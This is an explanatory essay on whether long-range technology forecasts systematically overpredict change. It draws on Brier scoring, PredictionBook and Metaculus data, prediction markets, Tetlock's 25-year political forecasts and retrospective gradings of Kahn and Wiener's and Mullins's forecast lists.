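# Do long-range technology forecasts systematically overpredict change?

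## What it means to overpredict change

Technology forecasting means predicting which inventions people will make, when those inventions will arrive and how widely they will spread. Governments have paid for it since at least the 1930s, when the sociologist William Ogburn directed *Technological trends and national policy* (1937) for the US National Resources Committee. A forecast's *horizon* is the time between when it is made and the date it refers to, and a horizon of ten years or more usually counts as long-range. Many people suspect that long-range technology forecasts *overpredict* change, meaning that the developments in them happen less often, later or on a smaller scale than the forecasters expected. The reverse error is *underprediction*.

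Anyone who has to act on a ten-year forecast needs to know whether such forecasts overpredict change, and by how much. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) took up the question in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaking foundation whose staff include forecasts in their grant decisions. If long-range forecasts all run high by a steady margin, a reader can subtract it, but if only some kinds run high, subtracting it from all of them makes the accurate ones worse. The size of the margin matters too. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, compared experts' forecasts for 559 new product ideas with the outcomes, and they point out that a highly ranked idea with a 75% chance of reaching the market is very different from one with a 40% chance. Somebody deciding how seriously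 to take an *AI timeline*, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, has the same problem.

### Never, late, or less than forecast

The word "overpredict" can cover several kinds of error, as a forecast in Muehlhauser's collection shows. In 1972 a forecaster expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level measured at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was wrong as a yes-or-no prediction, and its date was about five years too early on a 28-year horizon. It did rather well on the size of the change, since the level rose about 43 parts per million from roughly 327 in 1972, or about four-fifths of the predicted 53.

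When a quantity rises smoothly, the three errors occur together, and one can roughly convert one into another. With inventions, they can occur separately. *What we got wrong*, from the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), reviewed failed predictions and found some of each. In 2005, futurists at British Telecom expected scientists to bring back extinct species by 2010, which did not happen. The review counts self-driving cars as late, while mobile phones and televisions came earlier than forecasters expected. An example of an error in size is a 1983 article, which calculated that, at the pace of 1960 to 1980, the share of American married women aged 25 to 44 in the labour force would reach 97.1% within fifteen years. Married women's participation levelled off at around 60%.

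A forecast that comes true late does different damage from one that never comes true. A utility that builds power stations for demand that arrives five years late has idle plants for five years, while one that builds for demand that never arrives loses its investment. Yet people who grade old forecasts often treat the two errors as one. In a study of past long-range forecasts commissioned by Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018) read every forecast as a claim that "event X will first occur in approximately year Y". This made it possible to grade forecasts as "approximately correct", but it also led to counterintuitive verdicts in many cases, and Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the study.

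### Measuring the bias

A forecast with a probability attached is easier to grade, but rarely on its own, because someone who gave 70% to an event that didn't happen may have judged the odds well. Grading takes many forecasts that have *resolved*, meaning that someone has settled each as yes, no or a value once the outcome was known. Forecasters have good *calibration* when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the things they gave 70% happen. The *base rate* is how often events of a given kind happen, and it is the natural place to start a forecast.

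The usual overall grade comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worried about weather forecasters who "play" the grading system and report something other than what they believe. His remedy was to average the squared gap between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

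$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and under this rule forecasters can expect their best score by stating their real belief. Always answering 50% earns 0.25. In Brier's own example it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a forecaster with no skill beyond knowing that base rate would do best to state 30% every time, for a score of 0.21. (Brier printed 0.42, because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately; the modern version is half of his.)

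A simpler measure of overprediction is the average stated probability minus the share of events that happened. If 100 forecasts average 40% and 30 come true, the result is +10 points. A positive number means that forecasters expected more events than happened, and a negative number means that they expected fewer. Kohn (2020) teaches medical students the same quantity as the "mean error" in *Mean Bias, Mean Absolute Error, and Brier Score*. A 20% forecast misses by +0.2 if the event does not occur and by −0.8 if it does, so the errors of five such forecasts cancel to zero when one of the events occurs. Weather forecasters often use a ratio instead, dividing the number of times they forecast an event by the number of times they observed it. According to EUMeTrain's *Frequency Bias (B or FBI)*, this ratio becomes large and unstable when the event is rare. That is a good reason to prefer the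 difference here, since many of the developments in technology forecasts are rare. However, the difference does not show how large an error is relative to the actual rate. An error of +10 points is mild when forecasters expected 60% of events to happen and 50% did, but severe when they expected 11% and 1% did.

A good Brier score does not rule out overprediction. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) splits the score into three non-negative parts, one of which is the square of the measure above. A bias of +10 points therefore adds only 0.01 to the score. That bias would matter a good deal to a planner, who could easily overlook it in a Brier score of, say, 0.16. Because the bias is squared, the score also doesn't show whether the forecasts predicted too much change or too little.

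The measure tracks overprediction of change only if "yes" stands for change. Most forecasting questions have the form "will X happen?", and forecasters show a *bias toward yes* if their average probability is higher than the share of questions that resolve yes. But a yes to "will this government still be in office?" stands for no change, so a bias toward yes on such questions would be underprediction, and the grader has to flip them. The measure can also fail when questions split one outcome into ranges. If someone divides next year's oil price into five bands and gives them probabilities that add up to 100%, the average is 20% and exactly one band in five comes true, so the measure is zero however bad the forecasts were.

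### Overprediction without overconfidence

Overpredicting change is different from *overconfidence*, which means stating probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. People often call forecasters who expect too much change overconfident, but such forecasters can be underconfident. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 developments and 10 of them happen. This forecaster overpredicted change, with a bias of +10 points, but was underconfident because 20% is closer to 50% than the facts justified. Stating 10% for each development would have improved the Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09.

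Suppose another forecaster assigns an 80% probability to fifty developments, of which 30 happen, and 20% to another fifty, of which 20 happen. The stated probabilities average 50% and half of the hundred developments happen, so the bias is zero. But this forecaster is badly overconfident, because the 80% forecasts come true 60% of the time and the 20% forecasts 40% of the time.

Åstebro and Koehler distinguish overprediction from what they call over-extremity with a graph that plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and actual frequency on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration is the diagonal. Overprediction moves the curve below the diagonal, and over-extremity makes it flatter than the diagonal. Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002), in *The Calibration of Expert Judgment*, also use "overprediction bias" only when all judgments are higher than the matching frequency.

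Real forecasters also show these mixtures of bias and confidence. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) graded 1,514 forecasts by intelligence analysts, mostly about geopolitical events up to a year or so ahead. The average stated probability was within one point of the share of events that occurred, so there was almost no bias toward yes, but the analysts were clearly underconfident. Charles Dillon, in an analysis for Rethink Priorities of two forecasting websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus, found a pattern close to that of the 20% forecaster above. At longer horizons "things just did not happen as often as expected", while forecasts below 50% were underconfident. Correcting for overconfidence would have made those low forecasts worse, because it moves every probability toward 50%.

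### Early arrivals and missed developments

Many technology questions ask when something will happen and have no closing date. Grading only the resolved ones gives a biased result. Suppose that in 2020 a perfectly calibrated crowd gives each of forty inventions a median arrival date of 2040. By 2025 a handful have arrived, all at least fifteen years before their median. A researcher who grades only those will conclude that the crowd underpredicts change, and would conclude the same about almost any crowd, because inventions that arrive late cannot be counted yet.

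Dillon's *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (2021) shows how looking only at resolved questions can mislead. Of 41 "when" questions about AI on Metaculus, seven had resolved, six of them early. Because questions that resolve early are the first to be counted, Dillon went back to all 41 to check how many the Metaculus community had expected to resolve by then. The community had given eleven questions at least a 25% chance. Adding up the lowest probability consistent with each of Dillon's bands gives nearly six expected arrivals among the eleven, and four had arrived. This is weak evidence that progress was slower than forecast, although the resolved questions alone had suggested it was surprisingly fast. Eleven questions are few, commenters thought one of the unresolved ones perhaps should have counted, and three of the thirty questions with chances below 25% had resolved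 too.

Grading questions with a deadline too early can hide overprediction. "Will X happen by 2030?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline, but it can generally resolve no only after 2030 ends. Someone who grades only the resolved questions from such a set in 2026 will count too many yeses and understate any overprediction. Grading only questions whose deadline has passed, including those that resolved early, avoids this bias.

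A *missed development* is something that happened but that no forecast under study predicted. A list of past predictions cannot include any, so grading the list does not account for them. Ogburn's group picked out thirteen inventions for planning boards to study immediately, among them television, plastics, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker. Most did become important, but the list left out the electronic computer and nuclear power. Popular Science's *How predicting the future shifted from fiction to fact* similarly notes that most of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's predictions from the 1920s came true, but that he doubted nuclear power would be viable and missed much of what was coming in physics. EUISS deliberately excluded missed events such as Brexit and the Arab Spring. That is a fair choice for a study of failed predictions, but it means that its cases cannot show whether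 forecasters expected too much change overall.

If forecasters name 100 developments, 40 of them happen, and 80 others happen that nobody named, anyone grading the list will report heavy overprediction, even though the world changed more than the forecasters said it would. There is no obvious way to include missed developments in the measure, because nobody can count the things forecasters might have named but did not. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) set out to design a forecasting system that would catch what other methods miss, which suggests that planners take missed developments seriously.

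### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Thousands of long-range forecasts from the 1960s to the 1980s have now reached their target dates. Muehlhauser looked for systematic evaluations of them, found a few, and commissioned the Mullins study, but concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from any of this evidence.

Vague wording makes overprediction hard to measure. Some forecasts are precise enough to check. One from 1977 predicted that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, and one from 1987 predicted that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. But a 1964 forecast said only that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast predicted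 "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying their accuracy. A generous judge would find little overprediction in forecasts like these, and a strict judge would find a lot. Even a precisely worded forecast may be hard to check if nobody kept the matching figures. For a 1967 forecast of the US population aged 14 and over, Mullins found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

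Overprediction is measured by subtracting the share of predictions that came true from the forecaster's confidence in them, but old forecasters seldom stated how sure they were. If half of a forecaster's predictions came true, the bias is +40 points if the forecaster was 90% sure of each and zero if the forecaster was 50% sure. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a well-known list of a hundred innovations they expected by 2000, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, had to infer their confidence from a passing remark.

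Muehlhauser argues that a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can be right by predicting that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. Ideally, we would compare old forecasts with a baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year, a simple extrapolation, or a *no-change forecast*, which assumes that things will stay as they are. Such comparisons are mostly unavailable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem in his studies of political experts by giving every question a fixed set of answers, so that he knew how often random guesses would be right.

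Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies, or their funders, ever went back to check them. Forecasters who expect no check have little reason to be careful and perhaps some reason to be striking, so their overpredictions may reflect what they wanted to publish more than what they believed. EUISS adds that people who fear being wrong retreat into vagueness.

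Tetlock's work avoids most of these objections, but little of it looks far enough ahead. Most forecasts in his later Good Judgment Project had horizons of one to six months. His earlier project included questions with horizons of ten and twenty-five years, but only a few of the ten-year questions had come due when he published the main results in 2005, and he and his colleagues did not publish more on the long-range questions until 2023. Forecasts with probabilities therefore tend to cover months or a few years, and most forecasts that cover decades don't include them.

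## PredictionBook and Metaculus: forecasts with stated probabilities

In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, studied how the accuracy of forecasts with stated probabilities changes as their horizons lengthen. Few public sources were useful, because contests and betting markets mostly attract people who want quick answers, so he used two hobbyist websites, PredictionBook and Metaculus. On PredictionBook, which opened in 2008, anyone can post a prediction with a probability and later judge whether it came true. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, requires written criteria for each question, and moderators resolve it. For each Metaculus question, Dillon could get only the "community prediction", a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

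Dillon took 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, made by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions, and 798 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Of the PredictionBook forecasts, 36,248 were for events less than a year ahead and only 1,369 were for events more than five years ahead. Neither set extends far into the long range, but both include stated probabilities, which old technology forecasts usually lack.

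### Fewer events than forecast

Overprediction grew with the forecast horizon on both sites. On Metaculus, forecasts less than a year ahead had almost no overprediction, and the community's probabilities at that range were very well calibrated.

More experienced PredictionBook users were more accurate and less overconfident, but every group, including the most active, expected too many events at horizons over a year. Users who made a single forecast had an average Brier score of 0.245, barely better than answering 50% every time, while those with more than 100 forecasts averaged 0.153. The single-forecast users would have scored best by moving their probabilities almost halfway toward 50%, while the most active needed to move theirs only about 6% of the way.

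The Metaculus result rests on less evidence than its 798 questions suggest. Dillon counted each question at every horizon it passed through, so the groups overlap. Among forecasts more than two years out, only two questions reached the 90% band, both briefly and very early in the period they were open. Two row labels in the table of Metaculus scores are also wrong. They read "2-4" and "5-10", apparently left over from another table, but the text describes horizons of one to two years and over two years.

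### Why scores improved with distance

If forecasts become more biased at longer horizons, their Brier scores ought to get worse. On PredictionBook they got better.

| Horizon | Forecasts | Brier score | Score expected if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

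The last column shows the score users would have earned had their probabilities been exactly right. It falls at longer ranges because those forecasts were further from 50%, mostly on the low side, which suggests that people were answering easier questions. Whether a currency union will dissolve within eight years is a long-range question, for example, but "no" is a safe answer.

niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, separated the effect of distance from the effect of difficulty. This pseudonymous researcher, whose code Dillon adapted, made three comparisons on the same two sites. Comparing all forecasts with one another, whatever the question, showed almost no relation between distance and Brier score: a correlation of 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Comparing whole questions gave −0.05 on PredictionBook, so questions that stayed open longer got slightly better scores,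 and nothing distinguishable from zero on Metaculus. But when niplav compared early and late forecasts on the *same* question, which holds difficulty fixed, the late ones were more accurate on both sites. Distance does hurt accuracy. The mix of questions hides it, because people who ask about the far future tend to pick things that are easier to call.

Only the direction of that last result is dependable. The fitted lines rise so steeply that Brier scores would pass 1, the worst possible score, for forecasts made little more than a year ahead, which niplav calls nonsensical. The PredictionBook line made no sense until niplav dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts, leaving 849 questions. Estimates of how far ahead forecasts stop beating a coin flip ranged from under a day to 10²¹ years, depending on the curve and the comparison. When Metaculus later supplied its full data, the correlation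 across all forecasts rose from 0.02 to 0.08, which is still weak.

A forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, can also improve as overprediction gets worse. Suppose someone gives each event in a set a 20% probability. If 20% of the events happen, the score is 0.16. If only 6% happen, the same forecasts score 0.076. The forecaster now overpredicts by 14 percentage points, but the score is about half what it was because more of the outcomes were "no", and a 20% forecast is closer to "no" than to "yes".

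### A correction, and its author's doubts

Dillon looked for a simple rule that would remove the bias. Using only people with at least 25 forecasts, Dillon split the data in half, fitted a straight line to one half at each horizon, and tested it on the other half. Each line converts a stated probability *p* into a corrected one. The last two columns below apply each line to the average forecast at that horizon, estimated by placing every forecast at the midpoint of its ten-point band in Dillon's appendix.

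| Horizon | Correction | 20% becomes | 50% becomes | 80% becomes | Average forecast | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.940*p* − 0.015 | 17% | 45% | 74% | 41% | 37% |
| 1–3 years | 0.912*p* − 0.107 | 8% | 35% | 62% | 37% | 23% |
| 3–5 years | 0.893*p* − 0.084 | 9% | 36% | 63% | 33% | 21% |
| Over 5 years | 0.859*p* − 0.109 | 6% | 32% | 58% | 30% | 15% |

The bias rises from about 4 percentage points for horizons under a year to about 14 at one to three years, then stays between 12 and 15. Relative to the number of events that occurred, it is largest beyond five years, where users expected about twice as many events as happened. Users lowered their average forecast from 41% to 30% as the horizon lengthened, but the share of events that happened fell twice as far.

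These averages also help explain why scores improved at longer ranges. If about 15% of the longest-range questions resolved yes, someone who knew only that could have scored about 0.13 by always answering 15%, while the users scored 0.140. For questions under a year, always answering the average for that range would have scored about 0.23, far worse than the users' 0.162. PredictionBook's users knew a lot about the coming year, but at five years and beyond, most of their good score may have come from how rarely questions resolved yes.

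Dillon advised taking the formulas "with a pinch of salt". All but the formula for horizons under a year left the test forecasts poorly calibrated, and Dillon saw them as a rough measure of which way people had erred. Dillon wanted to warn forecasters about a common failing and did not recommend applying the formulas to long-term forecasts.

There are good reasons for that restraint. Beyond five years, the line turns any forecast below about 13% into a negative probability, and about 44% of the forecasts at that horizon in the appendix were below 10%. It also turns certainty into 75%, so even a near-certain forecast, such as that an existing satellite will still be in orbit, becomes a three-in-four chance. The upper part of the line also rests on little data. The appendix shows 194 forecasts above 50% at more than five years, and the half that Dillon used for testing had 82, so a few people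 who were wrong about the same few things could shift it a lot.

The appendix's bands also leave out about two-fifths of the forecasts at every horizon. Beyond five years, for example, they add up to 774 forecasts, while the text gives 1,369. Dillon does not explain the gap. One possible cause is that the bands exclude forecasts exactly on a boundary, such as 10% or 50%. People like round numbers, so this would remove a large and fairly constant share. The row for horizons under one year is also mislabelled ">1y". These flaws carry over to the estimates in the table's last two columns, which could easily be off by a few points.

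### Where the bias might come from

One explanation Dillon suggested is base-rate neglect, the habit of judging a case by its details and ignoring how often such things happen. Most PredictionBook questions asked whether something would happen, usually something specific enough to be interesting and therefore fairly unlikely. Dillon also admitted being reluctant to go below 10% on anything that sounded plausible and was years away.

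The fitted corrections are roughly what base-rate neglect would produce. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who weighs the evidence on each question correctly but starts from 50% when the true base rate is 25% will state odds three times too high on every question, likely or unlikely. Beyond five years, Dillon's line implies odds that were about four times too high at 20%, twice too high at 50% and three times too high at 80%. A reluctance to say less than 10% would explain only errors at the bottom of the scale. However, other causes could inflate the odds in the same way, such as people posting predictions about things they hope for.

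Dillon's other explanation was that people fall back on 50% when they have no idea, which happens more often with the distant future. Long-range forecasts should then cluster around 50%, but in the appendix, forecasts between 40% and 60% make up 15% of those for less than a year ahead and only 7% of those for more than five years ahead. This counts against the idea that people literally answer 50%, though not against the idea that they start there and adjust too little. One Metaculus question was a small example of adjusting too little. By late 2019, about 29% of the site's yes-or-no questions had resolved yes, but when Dillon wrote, the community gave a 39% chance that the thousandth such question would.

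A third possible explanation, which Dillon did not consider, is how the study sorted the forecasts. It measured each forecast's horizon to the day someone resolved the question, not to the question's deadline. Suppose 100 people each give a 50% chance to a different event happening within ten years, and they are perfectly calibrated, so 50 of the events happen, spread evenly over the decade. The 25 that happen in the first five years count as short-range forecasts, all of them correct. Of the 75 forecasts left in the group beyond five years, 25 come true. In that group, the forecasters appear to have given 50% to events that happened 33% of the time, even though they are perfectly calibrated overall.

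At least part of the growth in bias with horizon may therefore be an artefact of sorting forecasts by resolution date. This sorting only moves forecasts between horizons, so it cannot have created the bias of about 6 points in the whole set, calculated above. But it could make a modest bias at every horizon look small under a year and large after it. PredictionBook records both the date by which an answer should be known and the date on which someone judged it, as niplav notes, so re-sorting the forecasts by the first date would show how much of the pattern remains.

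The number of independent observations is also much smaller than 47,548. Seventy-six people made 68% of the forecasts, and one of them made 4,301. Many questions share causes. Dillon expected the pandemic to have affected many forecasts made in 2015, across all kinds of subjects. PredictionBook lets any user settle any question, though the person who wrote the question makes the final decision, so some of the outcomes are a matter of opinion.

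### Prediction markets since 2021

The largest body of newer evidence comes from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders commonly read a 30-cent price as a 30% chance. If contracts on distant events tend to cost more than they pay out, Dillon's pattern holds even among people with money at stake.

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades up to the end of 2025 on the two biggest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. As on the hobbyist sites, fewer than half of the questions resolved yes: 38.1% on Kalshi and 40.4% in the three Polymarket categories that Le compared with it. Le then fitted a curve that links the price $p$ to the actual chance $P$ of a yes:

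$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A negative $a$ means prices generally lean toward yes. A $b$ above 1 means prices are too close to 50%. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, $b$ was 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is 1.32, 20-cent contracts pay out about 14% of the time and 80-cent contracts about 86%.

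In both the market and PredictionBook, unlikely events happened even less often than forecast. The two differ at high probabilities. PredictionBook's 80% forecasts at horizons over a year came true roughly 60% of the time, while the market's 80-cent contracts paid out more often than their price implied. The markets' main fault is underconfidence. This can still produce some overprediction on average, because when most contracts end in "no", prices that drift toward 50% are more often too high than too low. The degree of underconfidence depends on the subject. For prices more than a month before settlement, Le found a $b$ of 1.73 for politics and 0.96, close to ideal, for entertainment. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also found that the calibration of sports contracts changes with the time left until they settle.

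*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. People who bought at less than 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, and people who bought at 90 cents or more gained 0.8 cents. On a five-cent contract, a 19% loss is about one cent, which means the true chance was about 4% instead of 5%. The loss also depends on how markets are weighted and grouped. Giving every market equal weight reduces it to 6.3%, and grouping related markets into one event turns it into a gain of 4.1%. The study also pools "yes" and "no" tokens. An overpriced "no" at five cents is an underpriced "yes" at 95 cents, so the result shows that long shots were overpriced but not whether "yes" tokens were.

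None of this evidence covers horizons of several years. Le's longest category is everything over a month. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) discusses a reason, unrelated to anyone's judgment, that prices further out may be unreliable. If "yes" on a ten-year question costs 10 cents, a sceptic who is certain the event will not happen can buy "no" for 90 cents and collect a dollar in ten years, a return of about 1.1% a year. A savings account may well pay more, so the sceptic doesn't buy and the price stays at 10 cents. Long-dated contracts on unlikely events can therefore be overpriced even if few people expect the events to happen. Kalshi and Polymarket have both started paying interest on open positions, which should reduce this overpricing but may not eliminate it.

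### Experts looking 25 years ahead

The longest horizons with stated probabilities come from the long-range questions in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, whose 25-year deadlines had all passed by 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change. Each forecaster gave three probabilities per question, for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

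| Question | Horizon | Share that changed | Bias (points) | Brier score | Score of a no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 5 years | 2% | +2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | 25 years | 12% | +6 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Border changes | 5 years | 10% | −3 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| | 10 years | 13% | −1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| | 25 years | 23% | −3 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

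This design avoids both of the problems with the PredictionBook data. The same questions appear at each horizon, so differences in difficulty cannot be mistaken for differences in foresight, and each horizon runs to a fixed deadline. Scores got worse with distance, as they did in niplav's comparison within questions. The bias, however, did not grow steadily, and its direction depended on the subject. The forecasters expected too many new nuclear powers and too few changed borders. In both cases "yes" stood for change, so the 25-year forecasts about borders underpredicted it.

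The forecasters expected about 50% more new nuclear powers than appeared. This result is fragile because only three countries on the lists, India, Pakistan and North Korea, crossed the threshold. Each forecaster judged 21 cases, including Iran, which Tetlock and colleagues considered a close call. If Iran had tested a weapon by the deadlines, the share of changes would have risen by almost 5 percentage points and most of the bias would have disappeared.

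The answer scale makes the results less precise. It ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the researchers told participants to round down if they felt a chance was nearer zero than 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. If those answers stood for beliefs of about 2%, the average forecast was 1.3 percentage points higher than the one recorded. That would slightly increase the nuclear overprediction and remove about half of the underprediction of border changes.

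Specialists in nuclear proliferation overpredicted less than other forecasters, although the researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers that make their field important. At 25 years the specialists overpredicted by 4 points and the others by 6, and when the specialists gave a chance above 50% they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. On borders, expertise made no difference to accuracy. A companion article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measured how well forecasters could tell which countries would go nuclear, using the chance that a randomly chosen country that did so had received a higher forecast than one that did not. At 25 years this was 97% for specialists and 89% for the others. The article attributes such high figures to a mix of gifted forecasters and easy questions. Forecasters can be excellent at telling the cases apart and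 still misjudge the overall amount of change by several points.

These results may not carry over to technology. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years, and they left out countries such as Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. Inventions have no natural list of candidates, and nobody knows the base rate in advance.

If a risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years compounds to 41% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues did find that most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by less than compounding requires, a habit that could affect any forecast with a deadline. It tends to produce underprediction at long horizons, unless the first number was too high. The researchers point out that these two errors can cancel, so the small biases in the table do not prove that the forecasters reasoned well about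 either the risk or the time.

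## Technology forecasts checked decades later

Tetlock's experts gave probabilities for questions about nuclear weapons and national borders, but the record of technology forecasts over two or three decades consists mostly of lists without probabilities. Forecasters in 1967 and 1996, for example, listed what engineers would have built by a certain year, and other people later checked the lists. The reported hit rates range from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from what each checker counted as a hit, so the grading rules matter as much as the percentages.

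### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a former nuclear strategist at RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It lists a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely" before the century ended, from business use of computers and satellite television to human hibernation.

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts from industry and universities to independently grade a hundred forecasts on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong, and 5 a prediction that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 forecasts passed, which required an average grade of 2 or lower.

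Under that rule, a forecast could fail because the judges disagreed, even if most of them thought it had come true. If five judges gave it a 2 and three gave it a 3, it averaged 2.4 and failed. The judges did disagree a good deal, mainly over vague items such as new techniques for keeping fit. Still, Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, got nearly the same result when he went through the list himself because the low score puzzled him. He found that 49 of the innovations had clearly happened by 2000 and that another 25 had come close.

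A hit rate of 45% shows overprediction only if the forecasters were more confident than that. Kahn and Wiener called their hundred innovations "very likely", and Muehlhauser, who considered Albright's grading sound enough not to repeat, tried to estimate the probability they meant. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they considered every innovation on the main list likelier than any on the second, they gave each a chance above 83%. Since 45 succeeded, their forecasts would then have been too high by at least 38 percentage points on average.

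Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that most items had a good chance of arriving, which Muehlhauser puts at 65% to 90%. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it had a "great likelihood" of arriving, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Even if every item had a 65% chance, the list would have overpredicted by 20 percentage points. Kahn and Wiener also insisted that the book did not try to predict "any particular aspect of the future". Muehlhauser takes that disclaimer to apply to the book's broad scenarios rather than to the list of innovations, which seems fair because it is hard to call something very likely by 2000 without predicting it.

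This is good evidence of heavy overprediction, but it comes from one pair of forecasters. Some of their forecasts were far more wrong than those that came true late. The judges gave their lowest grades to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power generation. Decades after the deadline, neither human hibernation nor mining with nuclear explosives is in use.

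### A window around the predicted year

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 old technology forecasts. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that 38–39% of the forecasts succeeded at horizons up to ten years, and 14% at longer horizons.

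Suppose a forecast made at the start of 2000 puts a technology's arrival at the start of 2005. Thirty percent of five years is a year and a half, so the technology must arrive between mid-2003 and mid-2006. If the forecast date is the start of 2015 instead, the margin is four and a half years, and the window runs from mid-2010 to mid-2019. A technology that arrives two years late is therefore outside the window for the 5-year forecast but within it for the 15-year forecast.

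The rule therefore allows larger timing errors for longer forecasts, which makes the drop to 14% more striking. If timing errors had grown in proportion to the horizon, the success rate would have stayed level. Either the errors grew faster than that or more of the predicted events never happened. The 86% of long forecasts that failed are not all overpredictions, because a technology forecast for 2015 that arrives in 2008 also counts as a failure. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early.

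Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, enlarged the collection for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy, a website on the space industry, the team drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055. Forecasts with longer horizons were again less accurate. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which Open Philanthropy later commissioned, found no such decline. It applied the 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The success rate was 34% at ten years, about the same at 11 to 20 years, and 37% beyond twenty.

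The choice of documents probably explains more of the contrast with 14% than the mix of subjects does. In the later study, 34 of 65 forecasts from two NASA reports on the future of space succeeded, compared with 11 of 61 from a 1964 RAND study for which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer polled experts. NASA may have had an advantage because it was forecasting a field in which it paid for much of the work. A sample with more RAND forecasts and fewer NASA ones would have shown a much lower success rate under the same rule. The mix of subjects does not explain the contrast, because although the later study included population and the economy, its technology forecasts did as well as the rest, with 47 successes out of 128.

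The level success rate also overstates how well the long-range forecasts did, because the window for a correct forecast widens with the horizon. Mullins calculated how often a guesser who picked dates at random would land inside the window. The guesser would succeed 12% of the time for a 10-year forecast, and 23% to 38% of the time for horizons of 21 to 36 years. At ten years, the real forecasters' success rate was almost three times the guesser's. Beyond twenty years, their 37% was not far above the rate expected by chance. Open Philanthropy found these comparisons unconvincing, and no real person guesses evenly across 59 years, as Mullins's imaginary guesser does. But the comparisons do show how much of the long-range success comes from the wider window.

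### Never, late or early

In judging whether forecasts overpredict change, whether the misses were early, late or permanent matters more than the success rate. Adding up the figures in Mullins's tables gives most of the answer. Of the 423 forecasts in the main analysis, 152 came true inside the time window and 84 came true outside it. The remaining 187, or 44%, had not come true when Mullins reported in 2018.

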